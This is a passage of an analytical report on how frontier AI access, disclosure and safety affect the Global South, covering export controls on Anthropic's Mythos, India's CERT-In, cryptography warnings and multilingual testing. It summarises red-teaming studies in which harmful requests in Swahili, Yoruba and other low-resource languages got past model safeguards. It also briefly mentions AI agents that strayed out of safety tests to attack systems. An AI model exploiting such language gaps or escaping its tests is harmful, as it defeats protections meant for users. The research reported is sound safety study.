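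The end of the controls did not settle who could have Mythos 5 either. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to other American partners and to international ones. A note dated 1 July says only that access to both models "is now restored". A foreign partner could therefore still have had to wait for Washington's approval after the export controls ended.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The stricter filter applied to all users, including programmers in Lagos and Lima. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models for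 testing, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for research. Its announcement contained no similar offer to other governments, although Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

Both leading developers objected to how the government had handled access. Anthropic wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI, which could at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group, said such controls kept the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A clear American statute would help foreign users plan and might make sudden shutdowns rarer, but those users would still have no part in writing it.

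### The G7 talks on "trusted partners"

The directive arrived three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian-les-Bains in France. Representatives of several countries asked at the summit for a way around it. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the representatives discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

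Most of these conversations were with Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner on 15 June. A partner could be a country or a company, according to one of the diplomats quoted in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026). The stated purpose was to help G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China. French President Emmanuel Macron also met the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI on 17 June and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

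Photographs from 16 June show three leaders from the Global South at Evian: Kenya's President William Ruto (The Star), India's Prime Minister Narendra Modi (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026) and Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). It is unclear whether any of them took part in the talks on access. The diplomats described a scheme to benefit G7 members, and Kenya, India and Brazil are not members.

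The G7 leaders' joint statement on 17 June was more general. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. In its letter nine days later, the Commerce Department applied the phrase "trusted partners" only to American organisations. Even close allies therefore had to wait longer than a US company, although their leaders had raised the matter in person.

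The restrictions also gave other countries a reason to look for different suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The substitutes are therefore weakest at finding flaws before attackers do, which is the use for which governments most wanted access.

### India's seven months

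India's attempt to get Mythos is unusually well documented because its officials discussed it in public. On 6 June, four days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the news agency PTI reported that a few Indian organisations had joined. Unnamed sources put the number in single digits and said the group included both government agencies and private companies, but did not identify them (Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026)). At most nine of the roughly 150 new partners were therefore Indian. The report came 60 days after Anthropic announced the first partners.

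The Indian government wanted wider access. On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, told an industry conference that India was talking to "American counterparts" about joining Project Glasswing. Ten days later, the news agency IANS reported talks with the US authorities and Anthropic, and named American export restrictions as the main remaining obstacle (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). The June controls had ended almost two weeks before that report. IANS did not make clear which restrictions remained, but its report is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the company was still working with Washington on access for international partners.

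While the talks were still under way, CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyberattacks, set up what officials called a "war room", where staff tested important systems with other AI models in an isolated environment. IANS reported on 3 July that Krishnan estimated existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing, but on 13 July it gave the same figure for the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes had.

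The two claims are not interchangeable, because a model with two-thirds of another's capability may be able to do nearly all of a routine task and none of a hard one. Both are an official's estimates, and no published test supports them. The first is easier to believe, since much of security testing is looking for known kinds of mistake. But the remaining 30 to 40% may matter most, because governments wanted Mythos to find the flaws that other models miss.

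On 3 November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). That was 210 days after Anthropic announced its first partners. The sources did not say when access began, so the wait may have been shorter, but it was at least 97 days because India was still negotiating on 13 July.

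The sources expected CERT-In to start slowly, since "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The agency is using limited data in an isolated environment. This caution is sensible because scanning government systems with a foreign company's model may show that company where the systems are weak. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study misuse, and if it has a similar rule for Mythos, each Indian test would leave a temporary record with the company.

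On Anthropic's own forecast, the delay took away most of the head start that Glasswing was supposed to give India's agency, CERT-In. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Counting from 2 June, that period began in early December. CERT-In started its experiments only about a month before then, while the first American partners had been at work since April. The few Indian organisations that joined in June kept more of the head start.

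Anthropic was only partly responsible for the 210-day delay. The company selected the partners, but the US government helped approve them, and India may have spent some of the time on its own security checks. Public reports do not show how much of the delay each caused. A smaller country would probably have had more difficulty than India, which is one of the largest markets for American AI and has direct access to senior officials in Washington.

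### Small lenders and mobile-money operators

Even if a national agency gets the model, many of the institutions that poor people depend on may benefit little. FinDev Gateway, a website on finance for low-income people run by CGAP, a research partnership based at the World Bank, raised this concern in a guide soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. It singled out microfinance institutions (which make very small loans), mobile-money operators, small banks and financial start-ups. Many of them cannot afford defences like those of a large bank, and FinDev Gateway could not tell whether Glasswing's protections would ever reach them.

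The guide gives an example from July 2024, before Mythos existed. Criminals attacked a technology company that served hundreds of small banks in rural India, disrupting payments at nearly 300 institutions. Customers could not make digital transfers or withdraw cash. No financial losses were reported, but the case shows how a small lender can be exposed through a supplier whose security it does not control.

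The guide also cites earlier findings by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that cybersecurity rules for the financial sector are often inadequate in emerging and developing economies. Many countries have no national strategy for financial cybersecurity, or no specific regulations. Governments were already asking the IMF for help before April. These findings describe a general weakness and do not measure how much Mythos added to the danger, so they support a warning better than they support a forecast.

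The 2024 attack also suggests where limited help would do the most good. One supplier with access to a model like Mythos could search for flaws in the software that hundreds of rural banks share, and none of the banks would need an AI specialist. Anthropic chose its partners in a similar way, but a supplier to 300 small Indian banks would probably serve too few people to meet Anthropic's usual standard.

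### Do the fixes reach everyone?

Anthropic had two main reasons for limiting access. It said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos safely. A program's owner and an attacker can both ask the model to find flaws in it, and the model's work is much the same in either case. Anthropic also argued that it could protect many people through a few partners. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs widely used software, users in Dakar can install the same repair as users in the United States.

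Critics think this gives too little weight to time. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, an essay by the Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha, argues that a developer that holds back a model also decides who can prepare for the dangers. Others must prepare "from the outside, with less information and less time". Nugraha asks for early warnings, limited testing partnerships and exercises in sectors such as banking and energy, but does not demand that Anthropic publish the model. These requests are compatible with Anthropic's safety argument, because the company can warn a government without giving it the model.

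The two sides partly disagree about which software matters. Anthropic's argument works well for web browsers, phone operating systems and cloud services, which large companies repair centrally, but less well for a tax portal that a local contractor wrote for one ministry, or for a mobile-money operator's own payment system. No Glasswing partner has a reason to examine that code. To check it, its owner would need access to a capable model, or to someone who has such access.

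A repair also protects no one until someone has confirmed that the flaw is real, told the software's maintainers, written and tested a fix, and published it, and the user has installed it. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks, about 200 per partner on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the later steps had become the bottleneck. It did not report how many of the flaws had been fixed, or how quickly users in different countries installed the fixes. Without those figures, the claim that everyone benefits is reasonable but unconfirmed.

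Some indirect evidence suggests that failure to install security fixes is a serious problem. On 15 October, CERT-In warned of attacks by AI agents, some run by criminals and others that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests. *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that both kinds got in through old, well-known weaknesses. Fixes for many such weaknesses would have existed for some time, but the owners had not applied them. The warning concerns India and does not compare it with richer countries, where organisations also neglect updates, so it cannot show that the South is slower to install fixes.

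This evidence weakens both arguments. It undermines Anthropic's hope that repairs made by a few partners will protect everyone, because a repair does nothing on a computer whose owner never installs it. But it also suggests that many institutions needed other help more than they needed Mythos. If attackers mostly use old weaknesses, a small bank would gain more from a technician who keeps its systems up to date than from a model that finds new weaknesses. The critics therefore have a stronger case for demanding help with preparation than for demanding the model.

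Anthropic offered some help outside Glasswing. It released Claude Security, which uses its public models to search code and suggest repairs, and it shared its search tools on request with security teams it trusted. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing included about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of that number.

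On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Five days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting their most dangerous cyber abilities to users they had approved.

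### Who heard first in December

In late 2026, the developers withheld a discovery as well as a model. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and lets a computer confirm that a website or software update is genuine. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before everyone else.

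The US government gave the first public warning on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call in a joint statement that day, so at least some of them must have known about it in advance.

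Britain had heard of the discovery earlier. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre said that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain and the United States share intelligence closely with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in an alliance that has no member in the Global South. Other governments may also have been briefed privately, and would have good reason not to say so. Any government that was not briefed learned of the problem from the public announcement on 2 December and had to wait three more days for the companies to confirm it.

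On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against some of the newer, post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger from the mixed messages that followed. A central bank with only the public announcements could easily have concluded that the new standards were the problem, when the NSA was telling people to adopt them. The joint statement of 5 December made clear that the new weaknesses did not affect those standards.

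There were good reasons to tell few people at first. Any government that knew the details could try to use them, and each additional briefing would have made a leak more likely. The post-quantum standards that remedy the problem are also public, so a bank in Accra can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the older cryptography. But it cannot work out which of its systems to replace first, because neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms. The NSA listed several methods for operators to remove, but it wrote the list mainly for sensitive American networks and did not say that any of the methods had been broken.

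Outsiders can get some clues from the timetables for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought their move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's agency, which was also briefed privately, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. The companies' date may be earlier because two young companies can replace their systems more easily than a whole country can. In India, the central bank has set up a committee on stronger protection for financial transactions, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* (2026). This shows that the bank was working on the problem, but not whether anyone had briefed it.

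Whitehouse said that people who use reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything. About 70% of British internet traffic already has it. People with old phones that no longer receive updates will have to wait until they can replace them. Website owners may have less time. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will warn users away from sites whose security certificates use P-256, a common older method, according to Hindustan Times' *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline* (2026). That is 100 days after the companies' statement. A commercial hosting company will probably replace its customers' certificates, but a county government in Kenya that runs its own payments page will have to replace its own, or residents will see a warning when they try to pay.

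## Why do developers often understand effects in the Global South poorly?

Critics often say that large AI companies do not understand what their models do in poorer countries. Excluding these countries from AI governance does not prove this, because a company that consults nobody in Nigeria may still learn a good deal about Nigeria from its own records. Two works on the subject are mainly about exclusion. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that African views have had no meaningful place in the global debate on AI safety. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes countries that depend on systems designed for very different places and have little say in the rules.

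The criticism also conflates three failings. A developer may not know about an effect, may know but give it little weight, or may care but be unable to change anything by itself. Better information helps only with the first. A developer that gives an effect little weight needs pressure from customers or the law, and one that cannot act alone needs an agreement with its rivals or help from a government.

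Information about a model's mistakes can fail to reach its developer. Suppose a health ministry's symptom checker runs on a closed model and answers questions in Hausa around Kano, in northern Nigeria. The model tends to mistake one common description of a child's convulsions for shivering. Nurses correct many of the answers, but a few children reach hospital a day late. The developer could learn of this from tests before release, its usage data, a complaint, or the ministry.

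### What developers look for before release

Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so only ordinary quality tests could catch the Hausa mistake, and someone has to decide what counts as an error in those tests. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses tuberculosis as an example. A developer can tune a model to miss fewer cases or to raise fewer false alarms, but improving one usually worsens the other. The best balance depends on local conditions. A false alarm does little harm if the patient can get an X-ray that afternoon, but a lot if the trip to the hospital costs two days' pay.

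The Carnegie paper also describes what happened when Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to maintain. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads, but the existing tools had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. The government and a group of researchers had to label their own data and train a model from scratch. The existing tools were much simpler than a frontier model, whose training data covers far more kinds of road. Still, the customer found the fault after the makers had finished their tests.

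Some governments in the region have drawn up their own lists of dangers. Okolo and Raji summarise the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which groups risks under four headings: environmental damage; faults in AI systems, such as bias and poor data protection; structural effects, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Biological weapons and automated AI research, which are central to the developers' frameworks, are not among the headings. Developers have reason to worry about these risks, since an engineered pandemic would also kill people in Lagos. But a team that works through a developer's list will miss most of the African Union's concerns.

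Consultation could widen the list, and developers do some of it. Before extending access to Mythos Preview in June 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks working with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It also mentioned conversations with governments in general, but the US government was the only one it named. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader exercise, in which the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules in response. If a sample of that size matched the world's population, it would include about seven Kenyans. The exercise also measured what people want from a model, not what the model has done to them.

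Developers have put some staff closer to these users. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in India in 2025, and Google opened an AI research centre in Accra in 2019. Whether an office helps depends on what its staff do. Anthony and colleagues observed in 2024 that multinational companies often give their regional offices commercial work and keep their policy and responsible AI teams at headquarters, usually in the United States. Someone with a complaint about an algorithm therefore reaches a local representative who may be sympathetic but doesn't work on such problems. This observation is general, includes no figures and predates the Indian offices, so it is better evidence of how an office can fail than of how today's offices work.

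### What usage data show

Developers know most about how people use their services. In September 2025, Anthropic published usage data for more than 150 countries. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Nigeria scored 0.2, India 0.27 and Indonesia 0.36, while Singapore scored 4.6.

The report also found that people in countries with less use per person tended to use Claude more for coding. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) separated work, coursework and personal use. Coursework made up a larger share of use in poorer countries, with the largest share in Indonesia, while Brazil and the Balkans had the highest shares of use for work. Anthropic has also published a brief on India, which accounts for 5.8% of use on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, second only to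 the United States. Together with OpenAI's figures for Brazil, these publications are good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, because they show that both companies have studied their large markets in the Global South and published some of the results.

Developers can see much less in small markets. Anthropic's January report used a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from a single week in November 2025, and some of its country comparisons left out places with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a mistake like the one about convulsions. India's share of the sample is about 58,000 conversations, so about 58 of them would contain it. In a country with 200 conversations, there is an 82% chance that none would. Anthropic could draw a larger sample from that country, so this gap is partly due to where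 it chooses to look.

The ministry's symptom checker would not appear in Anthropic's country data, which covers only Claude.ai, because the ministry's software uses the API. Anthropic also sampled a million API exchanges, but it saw each one as a single request and answer and could not link it to the exchanges before or after. The sample covered only Anthropic's own API, so it would also miss a ministry that rents Claude from a cloud company.

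Even a complete record of the conversations would not show what happened next. The developer can see that someone asked about a shivering child and received advice, but not that the child got to hospital late. Anthropic estimated how often Claude succeeds at tasks by asking Claude to judge the conversations. These judgements gave a success rate of 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. Anthropic checked its measures against human judgement on a small number of conversations and considers them accurate in direction but not exact. The method would work badly for the Hausa error, because a model that mistakes convulsions for shivering will probably also rate its advice on shivering as a success.

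People who never use a model leave no record with its developer, even if the model affects them. For example, a bank officer who relies on a chatbot could deny a loan to a farmer who has never been online. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures that put internet use at 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide.

Usage data are much better at revealing deliberate misuse, because people's requests often reveal their purpose. Segun and colleagues describe how OpenAI reported in February 2025 that a self-described youth organisation had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI banned its accounts. Ghana is far from one of OpenAI's largest markets, so the company clearly pays attention to smaller ones too. But OpenAI could learn from the requests only what the group wrote, not whether it changed anyone's vote.

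Looking much more closely also has drawbacks. To find the Hausa mistake in its records, a developer would have to examine what patients in Kano say about their children's health, and many Nigerians might not want a foreign company to do that. Sharing detailed records with governments is also risky. Segun and colleagues mention that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 to delete posts it disliked. Aggregated figures are safer but the least likely to reveal a rare mistake.

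Governments and researchers have less information than the developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models and with what effects. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, adds in its summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that the four developers based outside the United States scored lower on average than the nine American ones, largely because they disclosed less about usage data, measurement of effects after release, and accountability. That is a problem for countries that turn to Chinese models to reduce their dependence on American ones.

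At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, developers made a voluntary commitment to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, Fortune (2026) reported. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four Indian organisations, but no Chinese developer. India's IT ministry wanted evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Such data would help a labour ministry plan training courses, but it would not show a health ministry which patients had received bad advice.

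### Who can report a mistake

Complaints could alert a developer to mistakes it can't find in its records. When users of Claude.ai send feedback on an answer, Anthropic treats that as permission to read the conversation, so its staff can see the particular mistake. But the mother in Kano uses the ministry's app. She has no account with the company whose model it runs on, and may not know which company that is. Unless the ministry builds a way to report bad advice and passes the reports on to the developer, her complaint will probably go no further than the clinic.

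Suppose she does write to the developer, in Hausa. The company can have its own model translate the message, which would be good enough for most complaints but least reliable for this one, because the model misunderstands the phrase she is complaining about. The developer would need a Hausa speaker to read the original, and someone would first have to notice that the translation was wrong. Wan and colleagues checked whether companies disclose a way to submit feedback and summarise what they receive, but their definition of that question does not cover language.

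A developer can also easily overlook a letter from one patient. Segun and colleagues propose an early-warning system for Africa, with sets of tests in more than 25 African languages. If such a system also gathered reports from clinics and schools, it could send a developer fifty similar cases at once, with translations checked by a native speaker. Developers would not need to understand every country for this to work, but each would need to provide a contact person.

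### What deployers pass on

A nurse who corrects a health app's advice has information that the developer lacks. Her correction helps her patient, but nobody else learns of it unless the health ministry collects it. The ministry has reasons not to share it with the developer, including patients' privacy and the embarrassment of having bought a faulty service. If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no data automatically, not even the requests sent to the model.

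Developers can learn a lot when deployers share results, as a study in Kenya shows. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study OpenAI took part in, examined nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI could not have learned this from its own records. But learning it took a formal study with a willing partner, and clinics that volunteer for such studies are probably better run than most.

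A missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children on 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations there. Amnesty International and other investigators concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. US forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American company Palantir that used Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei told Bloomberg, "We don't know exactly how these models were used."

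Amodei nevertheless said that the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. The Next Web objects that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the military followed the rule. This seems right, since Anthropic had set a condition on the use of its model but had no evident way to check whether its customer met it.

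The role of the AI tools is still disputed, and none of the accounts cited here establishes what Claude did. Pentagon investigators found that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven had contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg report that the French site Developpez.com summarised in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Palantir denies fault and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Even American senators had trouble getting them, and in June a Senate committee approved a bill that would limit the defence secretary's travel money until the department released the inquiry.

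Military secrecy makes Minab an extreme case, and a health ministry would have far less reason to hide how it uses a model. But developers commonly supply a software company that builds a product for a customer, and only the customer sees the results. The families in Minab were also outside every channel through which Anthropic normally hears about problems. They were not its users, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, and they could hardly have known that its model was part of the system.

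News coverage did produce a public record of the Minab strike. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the strike, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), has an AI-generated summary based on a news article. According to the entry, Claude's exact use is uncertain. A monitor that relies on the press is much less likely to pick up a series of late hospital admissions in Kano than a missile strike that newspapers around the world reported.

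Better information might not have given Anthropic much control either. Earlier in 2026, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute shows that a developer can refuse a powerful customer but may be penalized for doing so.

### What developers' staff know

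The evidence so far covers what information reaches developers and what they publish, but not what their staff understand. Wan and colleagues scored disclosure, so a company can score zero on a question its staff could answer. Anthony and colleagues drew on exchanges with experts who work on the Global Majority, and Segun and colleagues write as African researchers and practitioners. Both are good sources on how developers look from outside, but they cannot show how often a release team discusses a country such as Nigeria, or what it gets wrong.

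A researcher could easily test this understanding directly by asking the people who approve releases to name their model's most common uses in Nigeria, the languages in which it performs worst and the last serious complaint from the country, then comparing their answers with the company's records. If the records were good but the answers were poor, the problem would be how the company uses its information. If the records were empty, the company would need to collect more.

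The leading American developers currently appear to know a good deal about how people in large markets use their consumer services. They are much less able to learn about small markets, services built by other organisations, and what happens after a conversation ends. How much weight they give to what they know is a separate question.

### Counting people or counting countries

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a hypothetical payment system that serves 80% of a country of 20 million would affect only 16 million. But if the system stopped for a week, it would be a national emergency, because many employers could not pay wages, shops could not pay their suppliers, and families could not receive money from relatives in the city. With the same coverage, a payment system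 would reach Anthropic's figure only in a country of more than 125 million people, and only about ten countries in the Global South are that large.

Anthropic's figure describes most partners, not all, and the payment system would meet the broader condition that a successful attack could be catastrophic. The system may also benefit indirectly, because many partners maintain software that organisations in other countries rely on. Anthropic might therefore accept such a system, but a developer that measures importance mainly by the number of people affected may overlook it.

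Counting the people affected by an attack does not show how much each person is harmed, which depends on what else they can use. If an attack disables one payment app for 16 million people spread over forty countries, most of them can pay with a bank card or a different app. If all 16 million live in one country and the app is its main means of payment, neighbours who might have lent them money cannot pay either. There is still a good argument for counting people, because it treats a person in Malawi and a person in Germany as equals and, when few organisations can have a model, directs the model to where it may protect the most people.

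A developer could allow for this by asking what share of a country depends on a system and what people would use if it failed. Most central banks could answer both questions quickly. Since the information is easy to get, a developer that disregarded such a system would probably do so because of how it ranks harms, which more data on the country would not change.

### An effect that no test of a model would find

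AI companies' demand for memory chips is making phones more expensive. Data centres and phones both need memory, and supply agreements and orders for AI now take up about half of the available capacity. In its release *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), the market research firm IDC estimated that memory costs had risen by about 350% in a year. It expected makers of cheap phones to suffer most, because they must raise prices or accept lower profits.

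*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025 and that IDC, in its December forecast, expects about 180 million in 2027. IDC's previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Under the December forecast, phones priced below $200 would fall from 42% to 19% of all new phones in two years.

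Some of those phones will still be sold at a higher price. A model that goes from $190 to $230, for example, leaves the under-$200 category, and IDC's figures imply that shipments of phones above $200 will rise from about 737 million to 773 million. But that increase replaces only about a tenth of the cheap phones that disappear. The forecast rise in the average price, 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, overstates how much the price of individual phones will rise because, as GeekRadar explains, the average also goes up when fewer cheap phones are sold. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10 to 30%.

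These forecasts are worldwide, so they do not show which countries will lose most. People in poorer countries are probably the main buyers of new phones under $200, and for many of them a phone is the only way to get online. Some will keep old phones for longer, even after security updates stop, and others will not get a first phone. The African Union's strategy includes unequal access to AI among its dangers, and in this case the growth of AI itself makes access more unequal.

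No safety test would reveal this effect on phone prices, however many languages it covered, because a developer tests one model at a time and the shortage comes from the memory used by all the industry's data centres together. Developers don't lack information about the shortage, since IDC publishes its forecasts and names AI demand as the main cause. If one developer bought less memory, a rival would probably buy what it left, and a phone in Kano would cost the same. A finance ministry that taxes imported phones has more influence over their price than any single developer. According to Gangwar, IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, with no relief for phone buyers before the second half of 2028.

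## Do safeguards work as well in the languages of the Global South?

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 complied with harmful requests much more often in low-resource languages than in English. These languages have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are low-resource languages, even though each has tens of millions of speakers. Developers can test how their models behave in Hausa before releasing them.

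*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports that deliberate attempts to get harmful help in Swahili succeeded about 83% of the time against one model from 2023. When Marx and Dunaiski tested commercial models in 2026, single requests of this kind mostly failed. Longer conversations in low-resource languages still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language, but rates in English were comparable. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that thin safety data in African languages may explain the remaining harmful answers. That is hard to reconcile with the English results, since English has far more safety data and longer English conversations produced harmful answers about as often.

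### Why protection learned in English may not carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with good answers, and on people's ratings of its responses. Most of this material is in English. A model trained on plenty of Hausa text may connect a harmful request in Hausa with what it learned in English and refuse, but one trained on little may recognise the topic and miss the intent, or misunderstand the request entirely. African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*).

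Many services add a filter, a separate and usually smaller model that checks the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. A filter trained on little text in a language can let a threat in that language through or block a harmless question about medicine.

Tests can miss these failures. Researchers often write test questions in English and translate them by machine, but *SEA-Guard* (2026) warns that machine translation works poorly for many Southeast Asian languages and often leaves out sensitive local subjects. If a translated question is too garbled to understand, the model's response doesn't show whether its safeguards work in that language.

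Researchers increasingly use another AI model to grade the answers. Government AI institutes, including those of Kenya and Singapore, tried this in a joint exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that AI graders are a promising start but that people still need to check them, especially on subtle harms. Onuoha and colleagues describe another joint exercise, on AI agents, in which AI and human graders disagreed most in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi. They also cite a Hausa test set on which AI and human graders agreed only about 69% of the time.

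### Refusals and answers too garbled to help

A model that responds to a dangerous request in broken Yoruba neither helps nor refuses. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "incidental non-assistance". This kind of safety may disappear as the model's Yoruba improves. Until then, the model will also garble its answers to ordinary questions, such as a parent's question about a child's fever.

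*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared how models responded to harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two Llama models and Aya 101, all open-weight, refused many harmful requests in English but none in Yoruba. Where measured harm in Yoruba was low, the model had often not understood the request. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages well and rarely gave harmful help in any of them, so better comprehension does not have to make a model more dangerous. All of these models are now old.

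Azime and colleagues' AfriGuard dataset gives more current results. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. An AI model wrote local situations for each country, then two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation. Native speakers judged whether the situations were realistic, labelled the requests, and corrected the machine translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded 2,500 answers from each of ten models, and people checked a sample of its grades. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

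| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
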